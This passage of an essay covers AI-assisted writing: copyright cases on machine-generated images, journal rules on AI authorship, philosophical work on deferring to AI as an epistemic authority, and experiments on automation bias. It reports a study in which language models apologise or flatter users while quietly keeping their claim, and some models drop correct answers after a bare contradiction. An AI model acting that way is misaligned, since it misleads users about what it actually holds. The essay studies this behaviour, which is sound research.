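*Thaler v. Perlmutter* settled only the extreme case, in which the named author is a machine. Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture and named his software, the Creativity Machine, as its author. He conceded that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship", according to *Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright*, but argued that the requirement had no basis in law. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the author must be human. It reasoned that copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and that some rights pass to the author's surviving spouse or children, which makes little sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* notes that the ruling left open how much a human has to contribute.

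*Allen v. Perlmutter* raises this question. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four pictures each time. He could choose one and ask for four variations on it. He then retouched the final picture in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Office offered to register Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the image Midjourney had generated. He declined, so the Office registered nothing.

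If Allen picked one picture in four each time, his choices could carry up to 1,248 bits, nearly twenty times the total Gwern counted for the eye in a jar. The Office considers this irrelevant because American copyright does not reward effort, and it compares Allen to an art collector who gives an artist general directions and turns down several attempts before accepting one. Allen replies that the Office applies a double standard. Photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part in the result, according to FKKS's *Copyrighting AI and Art*. But in the 1884 case that established copyright in photographs, the photographer had posed the sitter and arranged the costume, light and expression. The Office says Allen could only accept or reject each whole image, which makes his method sound like draft-and-approve repeated 624 times. But the variations feature, which the Office also describes,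 let him use one choice to shape the next set of pictures.

Allen's motion was still undecided when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared in July, and no ruling has been reported since. Even a ruling may settle less than people hope. Allen refused to show the U.S. Copyright Office his prompts, so the court cannot judge how detailed they were. The Office also says the case does not concern newer systems that let people edit an image step by step in plain English. Although the court will interpret the law for itself, it will defer to the Office on the facts, so it could uphold the Office's refusal to register the image without deciding how much control a person needs to be the author.

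A Chinese court has accepted an argument much like Allen's. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court decided *Li v. Liu*, in which a blogger had used Li's picture of a young woman without permission. Li had made it with Stable Diffusion by writing prompts, adjusting settings and choosing among results. The court held that Li was the author because these intellectual choices gave the picture its character, and it awarded Li 500 yuan (about $70). The US Copyright Office instead asks whether the person determined the picture's details. The Beijing ruling does not bind other Chinese courts.

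### A steered page and an approved one

Under the American tests, the parking page would probably fare as follows.

| How the officer made the page | What the officer's copyright would cover |
|---|---|
| Typed sixteen words, corrected a street name and approved the draft | Nothing, since correcting a name is not creative |
| Approved the draft after adding a paragraph on shop takings | That paragraph |
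| Wrote a full page and had the system tidy it | Whatever of the officer's own expression is still visible |
| Wrote a full page and had the system rewrite every sentence | Perhaps the structure, but not the argument |
| Steered the page through hundreds of choices | The words the officer typed, and possibly the selection |

The last row is unsettled. The argument against the officer's authorship is that the model wrote every continuation and the officer only chose among them. The officer also has a weaker claim to the arrangement, because the model wrote each passage to follow the one before, so the passages mostly came in order already. But each choice fixed part of the final text and changed what the model offered next, whereas re-rolling would have replaced the whole page. That is more like regenerating regions of an image, which the Office is willing to consider, than like submitting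 a prompt for the 624th time.

If a court accepted the officer's selection as creative, the protection would be thin. It could stop someone from copying the whole page, but probably not from taking a few of its sentences. A Loom user who types half-sentences has a stronger claim than one who only chooses, though the two may differ little in how much they controlled the text.

Legal authorship can therefore differ from a reasonable judgement about who did the thinking. The steering officer's main contribution was to recommend a trial, and copyright never covers a recommendation. Someone who took the conclusion and reasons from the system but put them entirely into their own words would have a much better claim to copyright.

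### Who answers for the text

Journals use authorship for a different purpose, to establish who is accountable for a piece of research. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets widely used criteria. As Draxler and colleagues summarise them, an author has contributed significantly to conceiving the work or analysing its data, drafted or critically revised the text, approved the final version, and taken responsibility for the whole work.

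An AI system can now do much of what the first two criteria describe, but it can't take responsibility. If a paper contains invented data, an investigator can question a researcher and a university can discipline them, but neither can do anything comparable to a language model. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, added in 2023 that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. *Nature* and the preprint server arXiv adopted similar policies that year, after a few papers listed AI systems as authors.

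The ban therefore has little to do with how much the system contributed. The paper on minimum spanning trees lists three human authors, though an AI generated its main ideas. The byline shows who is accountable for the proof, and a separate statement explains where the ideas came from.

The ICMJE criteria also exclude a researcher who had no part in the conception or analysis and only approved an AI's draft, because approving the final version is just one of the requirements. A researcher who planned the study and critically revised the draft would qualify even if the AI wrote most of the sentences, but correcting a detail such as a street name would not count as critical revision.

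Journals ask authors to disclose what the system did rather than credit it as an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics wants them to say which tool they used and how, in the methods section or somewhere similar. The ICMJE tells authors to check the output and to disclose the help in both the cover letter and the paper, acknowledging help with writing separately from help with data, analysis or figures. *Nature* doesn't require authors to declare AI copy-editing. That seems reasonable for punctuation, but Abdulhai and colleagues found that a model's grammar edits can also change what an essay says.

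These rules depend on honesty, and the ghostwriter effect suggests that many people would rather not mention the AI. Not disclosing AI use also affects people who didn't use AI. Participants in the *PEERPEN* interviews expected that once such tools became common, readers would doubt replies that people had written entirely themselves. A disclosure rule can prevent this only if readers trust that a text without a disclosure had no AI help.

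### Is a signature enough?

A sceptic might say that this responsibility is nominal. If the officer signs a page without understanding where its revenue figure came from, they don't know whether the page is right. The council can blame them for a mistake, and they can apologise for it, but they could not have prevented it and can't explain it.

The usual reply is that people have long signed work drafted by others. Ministers sign letters that civil servants wrote, and politicians deliver speeches that others wrote. People generally consider a minister no less answerable for a letter drafted by someone else, and signing it gives the minister a reason to employ good drafters and read what they produce.

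The reply shows that someone can answer for words they did not write, but these arrangements also depend on the drafter. A minister who doubts a figure can ask the civil servant, who remembers where it came from, has a reputation to protect and may have refused to include a figure they did not believe. A chatbot can produce an explanation on request, but the explanation may not describe how the figure got into the text. An officer who delegates to a chatbot therefore has to do some of the checking that a conscientious drafter would have done.

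Some kinds of ghostwriting have been harmful. In medicine, researchers have put their names to articles that others wrote for financial reasons, and Draxler and colleagues note that such practices led journals to develop authorship criteria. Although readers of a political speech don't usually rely on the politician having written it, readers of a drug trial do rely on its authors having examined the data, and authors who sign without having done so mislead them.

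How much a signer needs to understand therefore depends on what readers take the signature to mean. For a proof that Lean has checked, the signer mainly has to know that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. For the parking page, the council expects the officer to know where the figures came from and why the page recommends charging instead of a trial. The officer is ready to sign only if they can explain both without going back to the system. They are then responsible for the page in an important sense, even if the system wrote every sentence.

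## When should a person defer to the system's judgement?

An officer who has checked every figure on the parking page may still disagree with its forecast. The system might predict that shop takings will recover within six months of the first charges, while the officer expects them to stay down for longer. Nobody can look up the answer, so the officer has to decide how much weight to give the system's forecast relative to their own. Philosophers were debating how far to defer to doctors, scientists and churches before chatbots existed.

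### Authority over actions and beliefs

In *The Problem of Authority*, the philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He calls his answer the service conception, because it requires an authority to serve the people it directs. Normally, someone has authority over people if they would follow the reasons that already apply to them better by accepting that person's directives than by deciding alone. For example, a walker who wants to get off a mountain safely already has reasons to choose a good path, and can find a better one by following a guide who knows the mountain.

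Raz also holds that the guide's directive preempts, or replaces, the walker's own reasons. A walker who hears "take the east path" and then weighs this against how the west path looks is treating the guide as an adviser, not an authority.

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends a version of this account for beliefs, which she first set out in a 2012 book. On her view, a person should treat someone as an epistemic authority if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out themselves. The authority's belief then "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", where p is the claim. The person can remember those reasons but no longer uses them to decide whether p is true. If the system is an authority on shop takings, the officer should believe the six-month forecast and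 set aside their doubts.

Dougherty (2014), in *Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith*, finds it mysterious that anyone could see a good reason and not be moved by it. Zagzebski agrees that the psychology needs study, but argues that people who preempt, letting an authority's judgement replace their own reasons, will be right more often. She takes this argument from Raz's example of an investor who is deciding whether to sell some shares and knows only that a financial expert makes the right decision more often than they do. Keren explains in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that an investor who sometimes overrules the expert will make fewer mistakes than they would alone, but more than the expert would.

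### A source that is right nine times in ten

Suppose the officer and the system each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about the effects of parking charges. The system gets 90 right and the officer 70, and their mistakes are independent, so the officer does no worse on the questions the system gets wrong. On average, the answers divide like this:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 63 | 7 |
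| Officer wrong | 27 | 3 |

They disagree on 34 questions, and the system is right about 27 of those. An officer who always defers gets 90 right. One who follows their own judgement in half of the disagreements, with no sense of which half to choose, gets only 80. If they override the system in a share q of the disagreements, their accuracy is

0.90 − 0.20q

so even overriding it in one disagreement out of ten costs two percentage points.

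Now suppose the officer has some ability to spot the system's errors. They override it in a share h of the 7 cases where it is wrong and they are right, and in a share f of the 27 cases where it is right and they are wrong. Their accuracy becomes

0.90 + 0.07h − 0.27f

An officer who catches 60 per cent of those errors and wrongly overrides 10 per cent of the correct answers gets 91.5 per cent right, which is better than deferring. If they wrongly override 20 per cent, they get 88.8 per cent right, which is worse. To gain anything, the officer has to be nearly four times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. Knowing that the bank in the square is about to close might make them that selective, if the system's forecast depends on the bank's customers, but a general feeling of knowing the town well won't.

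Keren objects that beliefs differ from share sales, because someone who doesn't know what to believe can suspend judgement, while an investor who doesn't decide has in effect decided not to sell. If the officer believes the system only when it agrees with their own judgement, they will form 66 beliefs, 63 of them true. Always deferring would give them 27 more true beliefs, but 10 false ones instead of 3.

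Zagzebski replies that the authority can also suspend judgement, and the person can follow it in doing so. She adds that the right policy depends on how much someone values truth over avoiding error. But she overlooks what the officer learns by disagreeing. The system's answers are right 95 per cent of the time when the officer independently agrees with them and 79 per cent of the time when the officer doesn't. The system can't take the officer's view into account unless somebody tells it. The officer could therefore reasonably leave the forecast off the page, or include it with a warning. But the council is in the investor's position, because putting off the decision keeps parking free.

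Being more reliable than someone else is also not enough for authority. Keren imagines a student, Al, who knows that he would probably get a question wrong and that another student, Sue, would do only slightly better. Al isn't justified in believing Sue's answer. Keren concludes that a person needs grounds for thinking that the authority has good reasons of its own.

### Can an AI system be an authority?

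The arithmetic does not require the source to be human. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), the philosopher Rico Hauswald argues that an AI system can be an epistemic authority in a functional sense. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) explains that some philosophers require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons. A functional account requires only that the source be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge.

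Lange finds Hauswald's conclusion plausible. Some AI systems already give reliable advice, and in certain fields they make fewer errors than experts. Users often can't follow how a system reaches its answers, but patients often can't follow a doctor's reasoning either. Zagzebski had already accepted that a satellite navigation system can be authoritative for a driver, though she thinks trust between people makes human authority stronger.

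Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects that language models can't be epistemic authorities because they can't take responsibility for what they produce. In this debate, "bullshit" means talk produced without regard for the truth. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective in January 2026, and the title of his article is a question: why shouldn't there be reliable "bullshit machines"? Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine take a position between the two in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024). According to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice, they deny that AI systems can be experts but allow them a weak authority in certain contexts.

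Hauswald has the stronger argument about what to believe. A thermometer can't take responsibility either, but a nurse is right to trust its reading over the feel of a patient's forehead. Responsibility matters in deciding who is accountable for the page if the forecast is wrong.

The functional view still requires evidence that the system is reliable on the question at hand. Jäger (2022) stresses in *Epistemic Authority* that authority is limited to a subject and a time. If a previously good doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating that doctor as an authority. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) warn against inferring broad competence from success at a narrow task, which they call a fallacy of composition. A model that detects pneumonia on chest scans may fail on rarer diseases. A chatbot that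 proves theorems may have no record of forecasting shop takings in market towns, so the officer doesn't know whether its reliability there is 90 per cent or 60 per cent.

### Lange's objections to AI preemptionism

Lange uses the name AI preemptionism for the view that the output of a recognised AI authority should replace the user's own reasons. He sees its appeal, since some systems are highly accurate and don't get tired, but thinks three familiar objections to preemption apply even more strongly to AI.

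The first objection is that preemption encourages uncritical deference. A layperson may have a good reason that the authority never considered. Jäger retells a story about the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and left without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, apparently without learning whether the instructor had considered his calculations. Lange fears that users of a successful AI system will assume it has taken their reasons into account.

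Preemption can also entrench bad beliefs. Jennifer Lackey points out that people raised in an irrational community will choose its leaders as their authorities, and preemption then requires them to set their doubts aside. Jäger replies that an unreliable leader was never an authority, but concedes that this doesn't help people choose better ones. Lange thinks AI makes the problem worse because it can also select what people see. He adds that AI systems do not show hesitation or self-doubt that might alert a user. This seems too strong for chatbots, which often hedge, but their hedging may be a poor guide to when they are wrong.

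Finally, a person who lets the system's judgement replace their own reasons for a belief may get no other reasons in return. A doctor who adopts a system's diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan produced it no longer has a medical reason for the diagnosis. If a colleague questions it, the doctor can only repeat the output.

Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view, on which the output is one reason among others. He turns this into a rule. The user should withhold or reconsider deference if any of four conditions holds:

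1. The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
2. Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, the user defers. In 2025, Lange thought few systems qualified as authorities, because they would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice when one of the four conditions applies. Systems have improved a great deal since then, but greater accuracy satisfies only the first of these requirements.

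### Does weighing the evidence escape Zagzebski's argument?

Zagzebski's argument works against people who override a better source at random, but weighing evidence properly is different. In the example, the odds that the system is right are 9 to 1 before the officer's opinion counts. The officer's answers are right at odds of 7 to 3. If the officer's evidence is independent, the two sets of odds can be multiplied:

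when they agree: 9/1 × 7/3 = 21/1, or 95 per cent

when they disagree: 9/1 × 3/7 = 27/7, or 79 per cent

Either way, the system's answer is still the more likely one. So an officer who weighs correctly gives the same answers as one who preempts, but also knows which answers to be less sure of.

Weighing changes the answer only when the officer has unusually strong evidence on a particular question. Suppose they have two years of figures from the neighbouring town, and those figures would be twenty times more likely if takings were slow to recover than if the six-month forecast were right. The odds on the forecast fall to 9 to 20, a probability of 31 per cent, and the officer should reject it. Someone who preempted would keep the forecast and usually be wrong in cases like this.

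The multiplication assumes that the system hadn't already used those figures. If it had, the officer would be counting them twice. Jäger doubts that double counting is a general objection, because learning that an authority relied on the same reason is itself new information. That is true, but the information supports the authority's conclusion, so it can't help an officer who wants to use the figures against the forecast.

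Dougherty has a simpler method, a weighted average, which he compares to calculating a student's final grade. In his example, Maria, an expert, is 80 per cent confident of a claim, and a less expert friend is 90 per cent confident. Maria's opinion should count double, so the friend's confidence should become (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3, or 83 per cent. Averaging suits this example because both people are judging the same evidence. When people have separate evidence, their agreement should raise confidence more than averaging allows. Averaging would leave the officer between 70 and 90 per cent confident of the answers on which they and the system agree, though these are right 95 per cent of the time.

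Users don't need to do any of these sums to follow Lange's rule, which is closer to preemption than its name suggests. Zagzebski could accept its first three conditions, because they all concern whether the source really is more reliable. Outside the system's validated area, for example, nobody has shown that it is right 90 per cent of the time. If two equally reliable sources disagree, their odds cancel out (9/1 × 1/9 = 1). The fourth condition is the only one that weighs the user's own reasons against a source that still counts as an authority. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, starts from preemption and reaches nearly the same position, defending it in part but allowing rational disagreement in a limited range of cases. Lackey, in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), rejects both the view that one should always add the authority's reason to one's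 own and the view that one should always replace one's own reasons with it.

Zagzebski's argument therefore does not defeat the total-evidence view in principle. In practice, the view helps only people who are right more than half the time when they override the system, and the experiments in the next section suggest this is hard. The fourth condition is also difficult to apply, since users can rarely see what a system considered. Lange suggests getting around this by giving the system the missing reason and asking for a new assessment.

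### What steering and approving add

A person who steers still decides the aims of the text, but can reject only the errors they recognise. They have many chances to catch mistakes because they read every sentence, but they can't tell that a forecast is false just by reading it closely.

On questions of fact, steering can even make a page less accurate. Suppose some continuations predict a quick recovery and others a slow one, and the officer always picks the continuation that matches their own view. The page will then contain the officer's forecasts, which are right 70 per cent of the time. The officer would do better to steer the recommendation and ask separately for the system's best estimate of each fact.

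In draft-and-approve, the officer holds decision authority, while the system may hold epistemic authority. Dougherty similarly distinguishes the juridical authority of a sergeant over a private from the authority of an expert. A sergeant can have the authority to order a march and still be wrong about the weather, just as an officer can approve a forecast that turns out to be false.

How much approval adds depends on whether the officer approves right answers more often than wrong ones. If 90 per cent of the system's forecasts are right, and the officer approves a share a of the right ones and b of the wrong ones, the chance that an approved forecast is right is

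0.9a / (0.9a + 0.1b)

An officer who approves whatever sounds plausible might pass 95 per cent of the right forecasts and 90 per cent of the wrong ones, since a wrong forecast can sound just as plausible. Approval then raises the chance that a forecast is right from 90 to only 90.5 per cent. If the officer has independent evidence and passes only 30 per cent of the wrong forecasts, but still 95 per cent of the right ones, the chance rises to 96.6 per cent. If the officer passes right and wrong forecasts at the same rate, approval doesn't change the chance, and the officer is only what Lack and colleagues call a "signing authority".

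Deferring without checking can still be sensible. Dougherty points out that looking into a question may waste time if doing so is unlikely to change one's mind. He thinks people confuse this practical reason not to investigate with a reason to discount evidence they already have. An officer might skip checking the date of the market charter for this reason, but it would not justify ignoring the neighbouring town's figures after reading them.

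### Facts, meanings and values

Zagzebski's argument applies only where the system can have a track record, which rules out some questions on the parking page. If the system forecasts that takings will recover in six months, the council can check a year later whether they did. But no later event will settle whether the town's income matters more than the survival of small shops, because that is a question of value. A system might accurately predict how residents would answer it in a survey, but their answers wouldn't settle what the council should do.

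Zagzebski argues that people can accept moral beliefs on authority for the same reasons as any other beliefs, although nobody can get moral understanding that way. Someone who holds this view would need a way to identify the wiser judge. For people, she suggests admiration and long traditions, but neither yet offers much guidance about language models. She also allows each person to decide which beliefs are too central to give up. Even the officer's own values have limited standing here, because the town elected the councillors to make this choice.

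The system can't know what the writer means unless the writer has told it. If the page proposes a "one-year trial", for example, the system can't tell whether the officer intends charges to end automatically after a year. The officer may not have decided either, in which case the system can help by asking. Jäger describes "Socratic" authorities, who help others understand a subject by asking questions and rearranging their reasons, and who may not know the answer themselves. But the system may well be the better judge of how a busy councillor will read the phrase, because that is a fact about readers.

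People treat some things as their own to know in ordinary conversation too. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) draws on research showing that people often disagree about who is entitled to make a claim, as well as whether it is true. A chatbot that tells an officer what they "really" want to argue invites this kind of disagreement, even if it guessed correctly.

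### What happens when a user contradicts the system

Alnasser and colleagues tested how 14 language models respond to disagreement. Each model answered 210 questions in subjects such as health, law and history. The researchers had six kinds of challenge and used only those that suited the question, which meant three for each answer about a fact or an explanation and five for each piece of advice. They made each challenge at three strengths, which produced 32,340 replies in total.

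| Challenge | What it disputes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | The truth of the claim | "That's completely false." |
| Evidence or source | Its grounds | "That's baseless." |
| Competence | The model's knowledge or ability | "Your reasoning is flawed." |
| Established knowledge | Its fit with accepted views | "That contradicts standard interpretations." |
| Role | The model's right to advise | "You're not qualified to advise on this." |
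| Accountability | The harm it could do | "That advice could cause real harm." |

For each reply, another language model recorded what happened to the original claim, who or what the reply treated as the authority, how it treated the user socially and what support it gave. The models apologised to the user, praised them or otherwise took their side in 85 per cent of replies, but kept their original claim in 65 per cent. They softened the claim in 18 per cent, dropped it in 15 per cent and replaced it with another in fewer than 2 per cent.

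An apology was a poor sign that a model had changed its claim. The models kept their claim in 59 per cent of the replies that contained an apology and 68 per cent of those that didn't. An officer who reads "you're right, I apologise" may think the system has corrected the forecast when it has only repeated it.

About 96 per cent of the first answers to factual questions were correct, so a model that dropped one after a bare contradiction was usually giving up a true claim. Across all the questions, the rate at which models dropped their claims ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 40 per cent for a small DeepSeek model. Capability alone did not explain the differences. Models were 9 percentage points more likely than average to stand by their advice when the evidence for it was questioned, and 7 points less likely when their right to advise was questioned.

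The models sometimes deferred to someone else, most often by telling the user to consult a professional. They did this in 57 per cent of replies about health advice and 49 per cent about legal advice, but in only 6 per cent about facts. Alnasser and colleagues note that the models deferred less in politics and religion, where the stakes may be as high but there is no single recognised expert. Parking policy has no obvious expert either, so the officer shouldn't take the lack of a referral as a sign that the system's answer is right.

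The study can't show which replies were appropriate, because the researchers used the same templates whether or not an answer was right. They also stopped after one challenge. The language model that labelled the replies agreed with a human expert only 71 per cent of the time on what had happened to the claim, mostly because degrees of softening are hard to tell apart. Developers have since released newer models.

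By the earlier arithmetic, if a system is right 90 per cent of the time and an officer who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees without giving a reason, the system should keep its answer but lower its confidence to 79 per cent. Softening the claim is therefore often the best response to a bare contradiction. The officer will learn more by telling the system about the bank or the neighbouring town. If the new answer explains how that fact affects takings, the officer can assess the argument, whereas a reversal after "that's wrong" may only reflect the officer's own opinion.

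### Reasoning that looks like expertise

Many systems now show users their chain of reasoning, or a summary of it. Lack and colleagues argue that this can make a system seem to know more than its users. Steps such as "I revise that assumption" resemble a person thinking, so users come to see the system as able to judge for them. Whether they then defer to it depends on whether they also think it knows more than they do. Machines' reputation for precision encourages that belief. Lack and colleagues do not claim that visible reasoning necessarily increases deference.

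The reasoning steps a system shows may not describe how it reached its answer. Keren's condition for deference was that the authority has good reasons of its own, and unfaithful steps can make the user feel that this condition is met when it isn't. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which some clinicians saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Those clinicians had independent evidence of an error, which is what makes a reviewer useful, but they treated it as evidence of their own ignorance.

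Most of the paper is argument, and its authors describe much of the evidence about everyday use as anecdotal. They recommend discouraging people from asking models to explain their answers. They would rather judge a system the way doctors judge a drug, by how well it works in good trials, even if nobody fully understands why it works.

That is sensible advice for deciding whether a system is an authority, but it goes too far for someone writing a page of advice. There are no trials of parking forecasts for this town, and an explanation can contain claims the officer can check, even if it doesn't record how the system produced the forecast. The officer can look up six other market towns if the explanation mentions their takings, but has nothing to look up if it mentions only a careful weighing of the evidence.

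## How often do people accept AI output that is wrong?

In the earlier example, overriding the system helped only if the officer was nearly four times as likely to reject its wrong answers as its right ones. Experiments on how selective people are give very different figures. In one, experts dropped a correct judgement for a wrong one in 7 per cent of cases. In another, when people asked for an answer and it was wrong, they adopted it about three-quarters of the time. Much of the difference arises because the researchers counted different things.

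### From cockpits to clinics

Early research on automation bias often dealt only with aviation and pilots, as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) points out. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. The students with the aid were more likely to miss events that it failed to flag. Some also followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

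Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that both kinds of error come from the way people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks watches the one most likely to go wrong, which is rarely a system that is nearly always right. Each correct output makes it seem safer to look elsewhere. On this account, even a careful person who knows the system is fallible can miss an error. Better systems may make the problem worse, because an officer who has checked 200 correct figures in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

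Researchers have found automation bias even in people with only one task, so divided attention can't be the whole explanation. Output that is hard to verify may be enough to cause the bias.

In medicine, Kate Goddard and colleagues proposed a strict measure in 2012 that counts only cases where wrong advice overturns a clinician's correct first answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied this measure to 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with predictions from a working AI system. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

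In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert switched sides to match the system. The system was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38, which gives the 7 per cent rate (38/560). Goddard and colleagues had found rates of 6 to 11 per cent in other medical fields.

This is a share of all the estimates, not of the system's errors. If the system was on the wrong side of the line 140 times, for example, the 38 switches would be 27 per cent of its errors. Some experts might also have changed their answers without AI, since these estimates are hard to make consistently and no group repeated the task unaided.

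On average, the AI still improved the estimates, even though more of the switches it prompted were wrong than right. The experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with ten seconds per image. The experts gave the AI's prediction nearly as much weight as their own first estimate (0.44 against 0.55). An expert who first said 20 per cent and then saw a prediction of 40 would typically end up near 30, on the other side of the line.

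A study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, seems to show a much larger effect. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
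|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, because it doesn't compare either with unaided work. It also applies only to cases in which the system erred. The most experienced group's gap is 37 points, but only 30 per cent of the later suggestions were wrong, so spread over all 40 mammograms it comes to about 11 per cent, much closer to the pathologists' 7.

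*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study that compared the decisions of 223 health professionals with and without AI advice. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without advice.

### Puzzles with a chatbot at hand

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured both effects in three experiments, in which 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a parking permit and a ticket cost £11 together, and the permit costs £10 more than the ticket, many people will say that the ticket costs £1, when it actually costs 50p.

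Participants with AI access could open a GPT-4o chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. Those without AI solved 45.8 per cent. Those with AI solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right, about 25 points more, and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, about 14 points fewer. These averages include the many puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If having the chat available made no difference on those puzzles, opening it raised accuracy by about 46 points when the AI was right (25.2/0.544) and lowered it by about 27 when the AI was wrong (14.3/0.528).

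People who opened the chat followed 79.8 per cent of its wrong answers. Shaw rounded this up to "over 80%" in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, but the figure across all three experiments was 73.2 per cent. Both figures overstate the AI's influence, because its wrong answer was always one that tempts people even without AI. Someone who would have said £1 without help still counts as following the AI. The drop in accuracy is a better measure because it compares chat users with people who had no AI.

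Access to AI also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a scale of 0 to 100. Their confidence did not fall reliably as the AI gave them more wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The results fit that description, but the experiments mainly recorded answers, so some participants may have reasoned about a puzzle and still been persuaded by a bad explanation.

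In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Under the limit, people who used the chat at least twice solved 71.3 per cent of puzzles when the AI was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

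The follow rates from all three experiments show how selective people were when they had opened the chat.

| Condition | Wrong AI answers rejected | Right AI answers rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| Second, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 1.3 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | 0.8 |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 1.6 |
| Third, reward and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 5.4 |

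Only the people with monetary rewards and feedback passed the officer's threshold of nearly four. The comparison is rough, because the officer's threshold applied only to disagreements and assumed a system that was right 90 per cent of the time. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of the feedback, which showed people when the AI had misled them.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking or did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. These are correlations, so they don't show that lowering someone's trust would make them more accurate.

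### When the average hides the errors

If correct AI adds 25 points and incorrect AI costs 15, people can gain on average from a system that is often wrong. Let p be the share of questions the AI gets right. People break even when

25p = 15(1 − p)

which gives p = 37.5 per cent. The unrounded results put it at about 36 per cent. Applying those results to systems of different accuracy gives the following estimates.

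| AI right | People alone | People with AI available | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 46% | 46% | 36% |
| 50% | 46% | 51% | 50% |
| 75% | 46% | 61% | 75% |
| 90% | 46% | 67% | 90% |

With a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, people would solve 21 more puzzles in every hundred than they would alone. On the ten puzzles that the AI got wrong, they would make about seven mistakes instead of five or six. An employer who looked only at the average would see a large improvement and wouldn't notice that staff were accepting the AI's errors. People would also do much worse than the AI, mostly because they often left the chat closed and got the puzzle wrong by themselves.

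The calculation assumes that people would treat a system that is right 90 per cent of the time the same way they treated one that was right about half the time. They might trust it more, which would increase both the gains and the losses. It also assumes that the AI's errors are random. In practice, they may be more common in unusual cases, such as a market square with a bank about to close, where local knowledge is most useful.

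The break-even point also depends on how well people do alone, because people who are good at a task have less to gain from an AI's correct answers and more to lose from its incorrect ones. In the third experiment, people without rewards or feedback gained 26 points from correct AI and lost 12 from incorrect AI, so they would break even if the AI were right 31 per cent of the time. People with rewards and feedback solved 64 per cent of the puzzles without AI. They gained 17 points from correct AI and lost 19 from incorrect AI, so their break-even point was 53 per cent. These estimates are less certain because each person answered only one puzzle without AI.

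Finally, the calculation treats all mistakes as equally costly. If each mistake the AI causes does k times as much harm as each one it prevents, the break-even point becomes

p = 15k / (25 + 15k)

For k = 5, that is 75 per cent. A wrong answer to a puzzle has almost no consequences, but the town could face a legal challenge if a page leads councillors to believe they need not consult residents.

### What happened to "I don't know"

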